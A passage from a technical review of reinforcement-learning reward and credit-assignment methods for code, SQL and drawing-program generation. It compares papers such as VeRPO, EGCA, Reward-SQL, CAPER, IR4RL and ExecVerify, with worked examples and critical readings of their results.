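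If writing slow programs were a useful step toward fast ones, the pass-rate run should have solved more training problems in the end, and it did not. This result matters because calling slow programs harmful assumes that a policy makes progress by getting closer to the final solution. A policy could perhaps learn to write a slow, correct version first and then speed it up, as a human programmer might. The slow version would not count as progress under either the gradient measurements or the judge's labels.

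### What could explain the disagreement

The two papers agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both found that the plain pass rate adds little or nothing and that giving hard tests more weight doesn't fix it. They differ over the density correction and the separate outcome term, neither of which Li and colleagues tried. The difficulty weights they did use don't serve the same purpose as the correction, because the weights are usually based on sorting each problem's tests into thirds. If 100 of 110 tests are easy, the hardest third can include about 26 of the easy ones.

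The density correction doesn't obviously solve the problem Li and colleagues identified. Suppose the group of four above is run on ten tests. The brute-force programs pass eight, and the nearly correct programs pass only one of those eight. VeRPO's weighted sums would then be about 0.50 for brute force and 0.14 for the nearly correct programs, with advantages of +0.18 and −0.18. The update would be smaller but still in the wrong direction. VeRPO's weights help when a program passes tests that few others pass, but a nearly correct program may pass hardly any tests.

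The choice of model probably doesn't explain the difference, because both teams trained Qwen3-4B. With this model, VeRPO scored 3.5 points higher than the binary reward, while the plain pass rate scored 2.2 points lower. Differences in the training problems may matter more. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) used instructions with two constraints to compare a reward of 0.5 for each constraint met with a reward only for meeting both. Rewarding only full correctness can work better if the policy already meets both constraints some of the time. But when a policy starts out much more likely to meet one constraint than the other, partial credit can quickly teach it to meet both, even where the binary reward fails.

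The number of attempts accounts for part of the gap. Li and colleagues allowed one attempt, and in that setting VeRPO led by only 1.26 points. Some of that lead may come from not dividing by the standard deviation. VeRPO's ablations were all multi-turn, so they don't separate the two effects for single attempts. With several attempts, VeRPO can also give more credit to the attempt that made progress, which a single reward for the whole rollout can't do. This can't fully explain the gap, because adding a reward for each attempt's plain pass rate improved on the outcome term alone by only half a point.

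Training length may matter too. Each Nanjing run sampled about 786,000 rollouts and went through its training problems about 14 times. Wang and colleagues trained for at least 190 steps, or roughly 61,000 rollouts, which the Nanjing runs reached by step 60. If VeRPO's training stopped soon after that, its lead could have faded with more training. But the learning curves differ. The Nanjing pass-rate run was ahead from the start, whereas VeRPO matched GRPO on Codeforces for the first 50 steps, took the lead at around step 80, and was still improving when GRPO had levelled off.

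Other comparisons mostly support the view that plain partial credit makes little difference:

| Comparison | Reward with partial credit | Change from binary reward |
|---|---|---|
| DHRCL, Qwen3-8B | Pass rate | +0.5 points, average of six benchmarks |
| Magistral, 24 billion parameters | Pass rate | −2%, LiveCodeBench |
| RobustTests, Qwen3-32B | At most 0.1 for a failing program | +0.55 points, LiveCodeBench; +0.03, Codeforces |

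The Magistral experiment lasted 250 steps, and Mistral listed it among its unsuccessful approaches in *Magistral* (2025). Using the pass rate as the reward, instead of all-or-nothing credit, let the team discard only a third as much training data, but the final score was lower. The RobustTests figures come from Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*. Their reward is 1.1 for a program that passes every test, −0.1 for one that passes none, and a tenth of the pass rate otherwise. This caps partial credit below 0.1, but GRPO's normalisation largely cancels the cap in groups where no program passes every test.

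It remains unclear why the density correction helped so much in the VeRPO experiments. Neither paper reports variation between training runs in its main results. Wang and colleagues evaluated VeRPO only by pass@1, although the most consistent losses in the Nanjing study were in pass@16. Running VeRPO's full reward in the Nanjing setup, with one attempt per rollout, 768 updates and several random seeds, would show whether the correction brings a lasting gain. Running VeRPO's outcome term alone in the same setup would separate the effect of partial credit from that of the different normalisation.

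## Assigning blame to the first wrong step in an execution trace

A pass rate ranks failing programs more finely, but GRPO still applies the result to every token in a program, including the correct ones. *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation* (Kumar, Kumar and Gupta, 2026) keeps a test-based reward for the whole program but changes which tokens receive it. Its method, EGCA, runs a failing program and a correct one on the same input and looks for the first point where their computed values differ. It then applies the whole penalty to the code that produced the difference.

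The paper appeared at an ICLR 2026 workshop. It argues that credit assignment, not sparse rewards, is the main obstacle once a model writes programs that run but contain a small mistake.

### StepCoder: leaving out code that never ran

An earlier method, *StepCoder* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024), used simpler evidence from execution, namely which code the tests ran. The paper notes that a test can only check the code it runs, and gives an example in which a test input ran just 75% of a correct solution. StepCoder therefore leaves out of the update any tokens that no test executed and treats the rest as usual. It uses PPO and the same four reward levels as PPOCoder's test term.

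StepCoder also uses a curriculum to deal with sparse rewards. At first the policy gets most of a reference solution and only has to write the ending. Each time it succeeds often enough on a problem, the starting point moves back to an earlier conditional statement, until the policy writes the whole program from the description alone.

Dou and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B on APPS+ with each part separately:

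| Training method | APPS+ pass@1 |
|---|---|
| PPO | 31.7% |
| PPO with masking of unexecuted code | 34.6% |
| PPO with the curriculum | 35.5% |
| Both | 36.1% |

Masking added 2.9 points to plain PPO but only 0.6 points, about 11 of roughly 1,860 test problems, with the curriculum already in use. The curriculum helped more, which suggests that sparse rewards were the larger problem for this model on this dataset. The claim about credit assignment could still hold, because the untrained model solved only 29% of these problems and was often far from a correct program.

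Masking also has a built-in limit. If the tests run every line, StepCoder masks nothing and the update is the same as PPO's.

### From a reference solution to a blamed span

EGCA needs a correct reference solution for each training problem, which APPS+ supplies. A second language model, the debugger, reads the problem and the reference and lists constraints on how a solution should be built, such as the kind of loop, the permitted data structures or the running time. The policy never trains on the reference's text, but the system adds these constraints to the policy's prompt so that more of its programs resemble the reference closely enough to compare.

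EGCA samples 16 programs per problem from the policy. A program's outcome reward is the fraction of tests it passes, or 0 if it breaks a constraint. Its advantage A is this reward minus the group average, without division by the standard deviation.

EGCA then sorts the programs into four cases, checking for syntax errors first, then constraint violations, then correctness. Here T is the number of tokens in the program and |S| is the number of tokens in the blamed span S:

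| Case | What puts a program there | Share of samples | Advantage per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | It fails to compile or crashes | about 8% | A / \|S\| at the reported error, 0 elsewhere |
| Constraint | It breaks a constraint or its structure differs too much from the reference | about 12% | A / T everywhere |
| Correct | It passes every test | about 45% | A / T everywhere |
| Logic | It runs and resembles the reference but fails a test | about 35% | A / \|S\| at the first wrong step, 0 elsewhere |

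EGCA judges structure by comparing the two programs' syntax trees and their control-flow graphs, which show the order in which parts of a program can run. Both similarity scores must exceed fixed thresholds.

For a program in the logic case, EGCA takes the first test it fails and runs both programs on that input. It divides the execution into blocks, about 12 per program on average, and records the variables after each one. If S_k is the candidate's state after block k and S_k^ref is the reference's, the first wrong step is

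k* = min{k : S_k ≠ S_k^ref}

The blocks of two programs rarely line up exactly, so the debugger reads both records and chooses a block, k*. The tokens in that block become the blamed span.

In every case the token advantages sum to A. EGCA only redistributes credit within a program, so a group in which all programs earn the same reward still gives the policy no learning signal.

### A maximum function that starts from zero

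Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and the policy writes this:

```python
def largest(nums):
    best = 0
    for x in nums:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

The reference is identical except that its second line is `best = nums[0]`. The program works when the list contains a positive number, but for [−3, −1, −2] it returns 0 instead of −1. The two programs compute these values of `best`:

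| After this step | Policy's program | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| First assignment | 0 | −3 |
| Loop with x = −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Loop with x = −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Loop with x = −2 | 0 | −1 |

The values differ from the first assignment onwards, so EGCA assigns blame to `best = 0`. It must use the earliest difference because the initial mistake makes all the later values wrong too.

Suppose the program passes one of three tests and earns 0.33, while 13 others in the group pass everything and two pass nothing. The group average is 0.83, so this program's advantage is −0.5. If it has 60 tokens, counting a docstring omitted above, uniform credit gives each token −0.5 / 60, or about −0.008. If `best = 0` takes up four tokens, EGCA gives each of them −0.5 / 4, or −0.125, which is 15 times the penalty under uniform credit, and does not penalize the correct loop.

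StepCoder could do little here because it masks only lines that no test runs. The line `best = x` never runs on the list of negative numbers, but any test with a positive number runs it, leaving no line to mask.

Kumar and colleagues give a similar example, a function meant to find the length of the longest strictly increasing subsequence. The faulty version compares numbers with `>=` instead of `>`. For [1, 3, 3, 5] it returns 4 instead of 3, and the records first differ at the third comparison, which is between 3 and 3. EGCA puts the whole penalty on the span containing the operator.

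### When the first difference isn't the mistake

A difference from the reference can be harmless. Another version of `largest` might correctly start from minus infinity but end with `return x`, which returns the last number instead of the largest. A strict comparison would blame the first line, because minus infinity differs from the reference's −3. The debugger has to treat the two starting values as equally good and look further down for the error. Kumar and colleagues stress that the tests, not this model, determine whether a program is correct. But the model does select which tokens to blame, and they don't report how often it selects the right ones.

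Some mistakes have no tokens to blame because the policy left something out. In *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that in browser games, the code responsible for a failed action may be missing from the trace. Their method, WebCatalyst, instead records which functions ran during successful actions, then gives their tokens a larger share of a positive advantage and a smaller share of a negative one. This protects working code without locating the fault. In their analysis, functionality improved faster during training with this form of credit.

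EGCA's formula can also reward a mistake. Suppose the other 15 programs in the group pass no tests, and the faulty `largest` still passes one of three. The group average is now about 0.02, so the program's advantage is +0.31. The formula gives each of the four tokens in `best = 0` about +0.08, so training would make the faulty tokens more likely. Uniform credit would spread the same +0.31 over the whole program, most of which is correct. The published formula makes no exception for this case. It should be most common on hard problems, where passing a single test can put a program above average. A binary reward would avoid it, because a failing program could never score above its group's average.

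The constraint checks can also penalize correct programs. If the debugger lists a loop as a constraint and the policy writes `return max(nums)`, the program passes every test but gets a reward of 0, and its advantage is negative in a group with any successful programs. Kumar and colleagues say that rejecting correct programs with a different structure appears to be rare in their setting, and suggest skipping the constraint checks for programs that pass all tests. Under their formulas, a correct program that fails only the structural comparison keeps its full reward and gets the same uniform credit as any other correct program.

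### Five more problems on HumanEval

Kumar and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B on APPS+ and tested it on HumanEval and MBPP. These are the pass@1 scores:

| Method | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 78.6% | 65.4% |
| PPO | 78.0% | 65.6% |
| GRPO | 79.0% | 67.4% |
| StepCoder, masking | 78.7% | 67.0% |
| CodeRL+ | 81.6% | 67.4% |
| EGCA | 82.1% | 68.9% |

EGCA beats GRPO by 3.1 points on HumanEval and 1.5 on MBPP. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a 3.1-point lead is about five problems, and EGCA's lead over CodeRL+ is less than one problem. At a score near 80%, the standard error with so few problems is about three points, although comparing two models on the same problems removes part of that error. The paper reports no repeated training runs.

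EGCA also took 18% more time than GRPO. The number of rollouts was the same, but no run gave GRPO the extra time.

Both benchmarks consist mainly of short functions, so a uniform penalty falls on less correct code. The held-out problems in APPS+, which StepCoder used, would have been a harder and more relevant test, but the EGCA paper gives no scores on them.

The StepCoder row is doubtful. Its label mentions only masking, but its two scores are identical to those Dou and colleagues published for their full method, which also includes the curriculum. The scores may have been copied from that paper.

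A larger problem is that only EGCA's prompts included the constraints. Kumar and colleagues deliberately left both the constraints and the structural check out of the baselines. EGCA therefore differs from GRPO in its prompts and reward as well as in where it places credit, so the main table isn't a controlled comparison of credit placement.

An ablation in the appendix comes closer. It changes which part of a program receives the advantage:

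| Target | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest difference | 82.1% | 68.9% |
| Last difference | 80.2% | 67.5% |
| Random block that ran | 79.6% | 67.1% |
| All tokens | 79.0% | 67.4% |

The comparison with the random row is the paper's best evidence that the location matters. Choosing the earliest difference instead of a random block added 2.5 points on HumanEval, or four problems, and 1.8 on MBPP. If the random run kept EGCA's prompts, as the description of the ablation implies, the constraints alone can't easily explain EGCA's gain over GRPO, because the random run had the same constraints and still scored about the same as GRPO.

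It doesn't rule out the possibility that random blame does harm that cancels out a benefit from the constraints. A run with the constraints and uniform credit would settle this. The last row of the table looks like that run, but it is probably the GRPO baseline, without the constraints, because its scores match the baseline's to the decimal on both benchmarks. The paper's conclusion also says that softening the mask steadily lowers performance, but the appendix gives no figures for this.

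Evidence from outside training is similarly tentative. *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (2026) tested code repair by having models with 24 to 32 billion parameters rewrite either the span that a failing test pointed to or a random span of the same length. Across three models, the targeted edits beat the random ones by 11 cases to 1, but no single model showed a clear effect, and the paper calls the benefit of location "suggestive rather than established". Only 9% of the failing programs could be compared, mostly because many of the others passed every test available to the model. A training system has the full test suite, so EGCA should face this problem less often.

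### How much depends on the debugger

A debugger that can write better code than the policy might simply be passing on what it knows. To test this, Kumar and colleagues trained the policy with three different debuggers and also measured how well the two smaller ones write code themselves:

| Debugger | Debugger's own HumanEval / MBPP | Policy's HumanEval / MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 70.7% / 69.2% | 78.9% / 66.1% |
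| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B (default) | 84.8% / 79.2% | 82.1% / 68.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | not reported | 83.7% / 67.8% |

After training with the smallest debugger, the policy beat that debugger by 8.2 points on HumanEval. The EGCA paper concludes from this that EGCA doesn't work by copying a teacher, but the policy already led by 7.9 points before any training, when it scored 78.6%. Training with this debugger added only 0.3 points. On MBPP the policy stayed below its debugger.

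The more important comparison is with plain GRPO, which reached 79.0% on HumanEval and 67.4% on MBPP without a debugger. With the 1.5-billion-parameter debugger, EGCA scored 0.1 points lower on HumanEval and 1.3 lower on MBPP. The gains appeared only with larger debuggers, and the default debugger is a better programmer than the trained policy on both benchmarks. That doesn't prove that the policy copied the debugger, because finding the first wrong step is difficult and a weak model may blame the wrong block. But the results don't separate the effect of better localisation from that of other help, such as better constraints.

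Two further controls used the teacher directly. Supervised training on code written by the teacher lowered the HumanEval score to 60.9%, and reinforcement learning with the teacher's criticism as the reward gave 76.3%. These results show that other ways of using a teacher can fail. The first result is less surprising given the StepCoder experiments, where supervised training on APPS+ solutions lowered the same model's HumanEval score from 78.0% to 55.5%.

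The paper also doesn't test its claim about sparsity, because none of its experiments reduces sparsity without changing credit assignment, for example by sampling larger groups, as Pu and colleagues recommend. EGCA's gains, if they hold up, would show that better credit placement helps, but not that it helps more than extra rollouts. The method's main mechanism also applies only to the 35% of samples in the logic case. Kumar and colleagues expect the benefit to grow as policies improve and more of their failures are near misses, and they recommend using EGCA late in training.

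### CodeRL+ and tracebacks: the same evidence without a reference

*CodeRL+* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) also learns from running failed programs, but it leaves GRPO's credit assignment unchanged. It turns each failed program into a second training task, in which the policy predicts the final values of the program's variables on a given input. The reward is the fraction of values it predicts correctly. For the faulty `largest` on [−3, −1, −2], the correct values are x = −2 and best = 0. A policy that assumes the program works and answers x = −2 and best = −1 would earn 0.5.

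This requires neither a reference solution nor a second language model. Kumar and colleagues mistakenly say that CodeRL+ departs from training without a value model. CodeRL+ adds a task, but its main experiments use GRPO, which has no value model.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on 27,000 problems, with prediction tasks making up 40% of each batch. CodeRL+ scored 90.9% on HumanEval, compared with 87.2% for GRPO, and its average over three coding benchmarks was 2.8 points higher. Both runs had the same number of training steps, so CodeRL+ used fewer rollouts for writing code. Predicting only a program's output, or using randomly chosen programs instead of failed ones, reduced the gain.

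CodeRL+ has broader support than EGCA because it improved on GRPO for three base models and on two other algorithms, including PPO. In the one direct comparison, EGCA's 0.5-point lead on HumanEval is too small to matter, and the same doubts about prompts apply to its 1.5-point lead on MBPP. The two methods could be combined, since CodeRL+ adds a task and EGCA redistributes credit, but the EGCA paper reports no combined run.

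*BoostAPR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assigns blame using tracebacks, the lists of function calls that Python prints when a program fails. It uses them to train a model that scores each edited part of a patch. All edits in a passing patch count as good, and edits in a failing patch count as bad if they appear in the traceback. During PPO, the model divides the patch's reward among its edited lines without changing the total, as in EGCA.

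The labels are rough. Of 9,248 labels from failing patches, 62% came directly from a traceback, 27% came from a cruder rule that assigns blame to whole functions, and 11% were uniform because no better information was available. A traceback also shows where a failure surfaced, which may be far from its cause. The faulty `largest` returns normally, and the error occurs when the test compares 0 with −1, so the traceback would list the test but not `largest`. In BoostAPR's ablations, the reward for the whole patch produced most of the gain in accuracy, while line-level credit mainly improved training efficiency and performance on unfamiliar kinds of bugs.

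## Running unfinished programs: database queries and drawings

Running an unfinished program usually reveals little about its quality. If the policy has written only the first three lines of the earlier `total` function, the loop has no body, so Python can't run the code. A placeholder body would make it run, but the function would return nothing and fail every test, even though all three lines are correct. PSGPO avoids this problem by having the policy write endings for the unfinished program.

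Database queries and drawing code are easier to judge before they are finished. A programmer can split a query into subqueries that each return a table, and drawing code often produces a partial picture after each command. The partial picture can be compared directly with the target image, but datasets of database questions normally include only a correct query, not the correct intermediate tables, so the query methods below also rely on a learned scorer.

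### Reward-SQL: a query in three steps

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-SQL*, trained a policy to answer questions about a database by writing queries in SQL, the standard database language. The policy builds each query from common table expressions (CTEs), which are named subqueries that later steps can use like tables. For a shop's database, the question might be what the average order was worth in 2025:

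```sql
WITH recent AS (
  SELECT id FROM orders WHERE year = 2025
),
totals AS (
  SELECT order_id, SUM(price) AS total
  FROM items
  WHERE order_id IN (SELECT id FROM recent)
  GROUP BY order_id
)
SELECT AVG(total) FROM totals;
```

The first step lists the orders from 2025, the second adds up the item prices in each order, and the third takes the average. Suppose another rollout leaves out `SUM` and `GROUP BY` in the second step. Its query still runs but returns the average price of an item. The mistake shows up in the intermediate table, where the same order number appears on several rows.

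Reward-SQL gives each subquery and its resulting table to a 7-billion-parameter process reward model (PRM), which scores the query so far between 0 and 1. The PRM's labels come from a tree search that completes each partial query in several ways and records how often the result is right. Execution supplies the intermediate tables, the labels and the final check, but the step scores used in training are the PRM's predictions.

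The PRM sometimes gave high scores to valid steps that contributed nothing. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the policy's uncertainty about its next tokens tended to fall during successful solutions, so they gave more weight to steps with low uncertainty. This weighting can do little against redundant steps, because in 500 solutions they checked by hand, the average weight was 0.47 for solutions with redundant steps and 0.50 for the others. The published formula sums uncertainty across steps, which would always give the last step a weight of 0, but the paper's example gives it 0.93.

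With s_j as the score after step j and w_j as its weight, the method computes a running average:

m_k = (w_1·s_1 + … + w_k·s_k) / (w_1 + … + w_k)

In a query with d steps, the tokens of step i receive the final result (1 or 0) plus m_i + … + m_d. GRPO then normalises these sums, apparently using one mean and standard deviation for all steps of all rollouts.

Suppose the three weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The correct query scores 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, so its running averages are 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90. The faulty query scores 0.8, 0.3 and 0.25, with averages of 0.80, 0.55 and 0.40. In a group of just these two rollouts, the advantages would be:

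| Step | Correct query: sum | Advantage | Faulty query: sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Orders from 2025 | 3.55 | +1.59 | 1.75 | −0.13 |
| 2. Total per order | 2.75 | +0.83 | 0.95 | −0.89 |
| 3. Average | 1.90 | +0.02 | 0.40 | −1.41 |

The faulty second step gets a clear penalty, but the last step gets a larger one, even though it is identical in both queries. Under this formula, the sum always falls from one step to the next, wherever the mistake is, because every running average is positive. *DeepSeekMath* avoids this by normalising step grades before adding them up.

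The sums also have no cap. The first step of a failing nine-step query with running averages of 0.5 would receive 4.5, while a perfect three-step query could receive at most 4. The reward can therefore favor adding steps. This may have had little effect in practice, since redundant steps accounted for only two of 200 failures the team examined.

### A baseline that got worse

Zhang and colleagues evaluated Reward-SQL on BIRD, a benchmark with 1,534 development questions about realistic databases. A query counts as correct if it returns the same result as the reference query. They started from Qwen3-8B, after supervised training on queries in the CTE format:

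| Training | One answer | Best of eight, chosen with the process reward |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 63.2% | 67.4% |
| + GRPO, outcome only | 62.6% | 67.0% |
| + GRPO, outcome and process | 66.0% | 68.7% |

The process reward added 3.4 points to outcome-only training. But the outcome-only run ended slightly below its starting point, so it was a weak baseline. In a separate comparison with identical settings, the scores were 59.6% and 61.8%, a gap of about 34 questions. The paper doesn't explain why both scores were lower in that comparison.

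The scorer was at least as useful for choosing between finished queries as for training. Using it to pick one of eight answers raised the supervised model's score by 4.2 points, while training with it added 2.8. However, picking this way requires the model to write eight queries for each question instead of one.

The gains may also depend on familiar kinds of databases. On two benchmarks with scientific and hospital databases, Reward-SQL averaged 40.2% with one answer per question. Two models trained only on execution results scored 44.4% and 44.9%, though they started from a different base model.

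Running intermediate queries can also help without any step rewards. *ReEx-SQL* (Dai, Xie and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy run exploratory queries and read the results before writing its final answer. Each rollout gets a single reward, a fixed mixture of terms for the final result, format, similarity to the reference and amount of exploration, so the reward doesn't indicate which exploratory query helped. On BIRD, this approach scored 2.6 points higher than reasoning without database access.

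### CAPER: repairing and breaking clauses

*CAPER* (Ban, Shi and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to the main clauses of an ordinary query, such as the part that selects columns or the part that filters rows. Most clauses can't run alone, so CAPER tests each one by changing it inside a complete query.

A supervised model first writes one query for each training question. If the query is correct, CAPER damages part of it, for instance by changing `year = 2025` to `year = 2024`. It treats the original clause as better than the damaged one only if the damage changes the query's result. If the query is wrong, CAPER replaces the first clause that differs from the reference query with the reference's version. It treats the reference's clause as better than the model's, provided that the repaired query runs.

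CAPER doesn't require the repaired query to return the right answer, so it can label a harmless difference in style as a mistake, much as PRLCoder's labels favour the structure of a reference solution. The labels for damaged queries are more reliable because execution confirms that the change affected the result.

The team trained a 9-billion-parameter PRM on about 82,000 such pairs. During reinforcement learning, the reward for each clause is half its PRM score, plus 0.5 for the last clause if the finished query returns the right result. The system runs each query only once, at the end, so all the credit for earlier clauses comes from the PRM. The PRM's scores have no fixed range, and the formula doesn't keep their total below the reward for a correct result.

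For each clause, CAPER adds the clause's reward to those of later clauses, then compares the sum only with the sums for clauses in the same position in other rollouts. This prevents Reward-SQL's automatic decline from step to step. But CAPER treats all the CTEs in a query as one clause, so in the shop example it couldn't separate the missing `SUM` from the correct date filter.

Ban and colleagues compared three rewards using the same supervised Qwen3.5-9B model as the starting point. Spider is another text-to-SQL benchmark, and the middle column gives the accuracy of the most common result among eight queries:

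| Training | BIRD, one answer | BIRD, vote of eight | Spider test set, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 57.6% | 61.3% | 78.7% |
| Outcome only | 60.2% | 62.2% | 81.6% |
| Outcome + token matches | 57.4% | 60.5% | 79.2% |
| Outcome + clause scores | 63.6% | 69.6% | 82.6% |

The outcome-only run improved on its starting point here, so it is a better baseline than the one in Reward-SQL. Clause scores added another 3.4 points on BIRD, and 7.4 with voting. Ban and colleagues didn't repeat any runs, but the standard error of a single score is only about 1.2 points on a benchmark of this size.

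The token reward is a poor test of token-level credit in general because it credits a token only when it matches the reference at the same position. One extra word near the start can make every later token count as wrong.

It is less clear what the PRM learned from its labels. It ranked the faulty clause first in 84.5% of held-out failures, but the untrained Qwen3.5-9B identified it in 82.8% when asked to find the fault. The paper reports that accuracy fell to 45.5% without a weighting based on each part's distance from the mistake. But the published weighting formula gives almost every pair the same weight, because the faulty clause nearly always contains the mistake.

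### IR4RL: rewarding the change in a picture

Partial drawing programs can be evaluated without a PRM. In *Reinforcement Learning from Intermediate Renders for Image-to-Code Generation*, Kaduri, Feingold and colleagues (2026) used their method, IR4RL, to train models to reproduce an image as code. The code is in SVG, which describes graphics as lines, curves and shapes, or TikZ, a drawing language for scientific documents.

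After each completed drawing command, the system adds any missing closing syntax, renders the picture and measures its similarity F to the target. Command j receives the change it caused:

Δ_j = F_j − F_{j−1}

These changes add up over a whole program to the final similarity minus the similarity of a blank canvas, so extra commands can't raise the total unless they improve the final picture.

A command's effect may depend on earlier code, so IR4RL also passes each change back to the tokens before it. If command j ends at token b_j, the process advantage of token t is

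A_process(t) = Σ λ^(b_j − t) · Δ_j

summed over all commands that end at or after t. The full advantage combines this with GRPO's usual outcome advantage, based on the final picture:

A(t) = A_outcome + α · A_process(t)

For SVG, λ = 0.9 and α = 10 worked best. A command ends about every seven tokens, so the weight of a change roughly halves with each earlier command.

Suppose a program draws a sky, a misplaced cloud and a sun, each in a seven-token command:

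| Command | Similarity afterwards | Change | Process advantage at its last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| (blank canvas) | −1.0 | | |
| Sky | 0.2 | +1.2 | +1.22 |
| Misplaced cloud | 0.1 | −0.1 | +0.04 |
| Sun | 0.4 | +0.3 | +0.30 |

The cloud made the picture worse, but its advantage is slightly positive because of the sun that followed. With λ = 0, the cloud's last token would get −0.1 and its other tokens would get no process credit. With λ = 1, a command would get full credit for everything drawn after it. Both values did worse than λ = 0.9 in the experiments.

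For SVG, Kaduri and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 700 images with each reward. They measured likeness with DINO, an image model that played no part in the reward:

| Training | Illustrations, DINO | Icons, DINO | Average code length, illustrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 85.5 | 89.2 | 11,300 tokens |
| Outcome only | 92.9 | 95.7 | 5,700 tokens |
| Process only | 95.9 | 97.4 | 3,500 tokens |
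| Both | 97.5 | 98.3 | 2,500 tokens |

The process reward alone beat the outcome reward, and combining the two gave the best results and the shortest code, so the policy wasn't collecting rewards by adding commands. In a blind comparison, people preferred the combined method's picture to the outcome-only one 74% of the time. Results got steadily worse as the system rendered less often, which suggests the detailed feedback itself was useful.

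In TikZ, the process reward helped less on its own. At 30% of the training schedule, the score on DreamSim, a similarity measure, was 80.9 with only the outcome reward, 81.1 with only the process reward and 83.8 with both. Kaduri and colleagues argue that the two rewards complement each other because a program can improve with every command and still end far from the target.

The SVG score compares pixels directly, without a learned model, while the TikZ score compares features from a trained vision model, which could misjudge a picture even though the rendering is exact. Rendering partial pictures takes extra computing time for both formats, and no outcome-only run received the same extra time.

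### When a partial picture misleads

Kaduri and colleagues say their method suits code in which partial programs can be rendered and drawn elements persist as the program grows. If a later command erases or moves a shape, the code that drew it may keep credit for a likeness the final picture no longer has. The later command is penalized, but little of that penalty reaches code written much earlier.

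Code with no immediate visible effect is also hard to credit. A TikZ program may define a colour or a set of coordinates long before using them. The definition changes nothing on the canvas, so its process credit comes only from later drawing commands. With λ = 0.9, the credit from a change 50 tokens later shrinks to about 0.5% of its original size. The only other credit the definition gets is the shared outcome advantage.

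Some useful commands also make the picture worse at first. IR4RL fills unfinished SVG shapes with black by default, so a half-drawn yellow sun can appear black and lower the similarity until the model sets its colour. Propagation can offset the drop if the improvement follows soon enough, but it rewards a bad command in the same way when a good one follows, as with the misplaced cloud.

Database queries don't meet the persistence condition, because each step turns earlier tables into different ones. In the shop example, a list of order numbers is no closer to the average order value than an empty table, yet the query needs it. Rewarding similarity to the final answer would give that step no credit, which is why Reward-SQL relies on predictions of eventual success. Kaduri and colleagues suggest extending their method to web pages, animations and 3D scenes. Web pages would be a hard test, since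 one late style rule can move or hide everything that came before it.

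## Rewarding correct predictions of what a program does

Most of the methods so far run programs that the policy wrote to gather evidence about those programs. A policy can also learn by predicting what happens when code it is given runs. CodeRL+ uses this as a second training task, but the policy predicts only the final values of variables. Two methods from 2026, ExecVerify and StepCodeReasoner, also reward correct predictions about what happens partway through a run.

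An interpreter can check these predictions exactly, so neither method needs a PRM. The policy also can't collect rewards by adding easy steps, because it neither writes the program nor chooses the questions. But learning to predict what a program does more accurately may not improve the code the policy writes.

### ExecVerify: questions from a recorded run

In *ExecVerify*, Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on short Python programs that another language model wrote, each focused on a particular built-in type and method. They kept only cases where, before training, the model predicted the output correctly in at most three of ten tries.

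ExecVerify runs each program in an interpreter and records every executed statement, along with the values and types of the variables at that point. It turns this trace into two kinds of question. Control-flow questions ask which line runs next after an `if`, `for` or `while`, or when execution jumps back to an earlier line. Data-flow questions ask for the value and type of a variable that a statement has just changed. ExecVerify randomly samples up to ten questions per program.

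Consider this loop:

```python
s = 0
for x in [3, 5]:
    s = s + x
print(s)
```

The run visits lines 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2 and 4. One ExecVerify question could cover the value and type of `s` after line 3 first runs (3, an integer). Another could be which line runs immediately after line 3 runs for the second time. The answer is line 2, because the loop checks for another number. The policy must also predict the output, 8.

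The white-box reward, so called because it looks inside the run, is

R = 2 · ((1 − α) · R_output + α · R_white)

where R_output is 1 for a correct output and 0 otherwise, R_white is the fraction of questions answered correctly, and α is 0.5. Four possible responses would earn:

| Response | Output | Value of `s` | Next line | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | 2 · (0.5 + 0.5) = 2 |
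| B | right | right | wrong | 2 · (0.5 + 0.25) = 1.5 |
| C | right | wrong | wrong | 2 · (0.5 + 0) = 1 |
| D | wrong | right | right | 2 · (0 + 0.5) = 1 |

A reward for the output alone would score A, B and C the same. Rewarding answers to the questions as well can give GRPO a learning signal even when every output in a group is right. The rewards are "stepwise" because they cover steps of the program, but each response gets a single total, so they don't credit individual steps of the model's reasoning.

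In half of the reinforcement learning examples, the policy receives an output and must find an input that produces it. Several inputs may produce the same output, so these examples include no questions about intermediate states. The reward is 2 if the policy's input produces the output and 0 otherwise.

In a second stage, the policy writes programs and receives the pass rate on their unit tests as its reward. It no longer gets any reward for predicting states.

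### StepCodeReasoner: print statements as checkpoints

*StepCodeReasoner* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses print statements to expose a program's intermediate states. GPT-4o inserts them after important assignments, after loops and before a function returns. Running the modified program gives the correct values. The policy reads the modified code and, for each print statement, writes some reasoning and the value it predicts. It then gives its final answer.

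Unlike ExecVerify, this method gives each prediction its own advantage, with credit at two levels. The first compares rollouts with each other. It gives a prediction 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, then normalises these scores across the group for that print statement, as GRPO does with whole programs. The second level looks within a single rollout. If r_i is the score for prediction i and f_i is the fraction of later predictions that are correct, then

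A_within(i) = r_i · (1 + f_i)

A(i) = A_between(i) + 0.3 · A_within(i)

The final answer gets a separate advantage, which applies to the whole response.

Suppose four rollouts each predict three values, and two of them get the second value right. Comparing the rollouts gives those two second predictions +1 and the other two −1. If one of the two correct rollouts also gets the third value right, its second prediction receives 1 + 0.3 · 2 = 1.6. If the other gets the third value wrong, its second prediction receives 1 + 0.3 · 1 = 1.3. The two wrong second predictions stay at −1.

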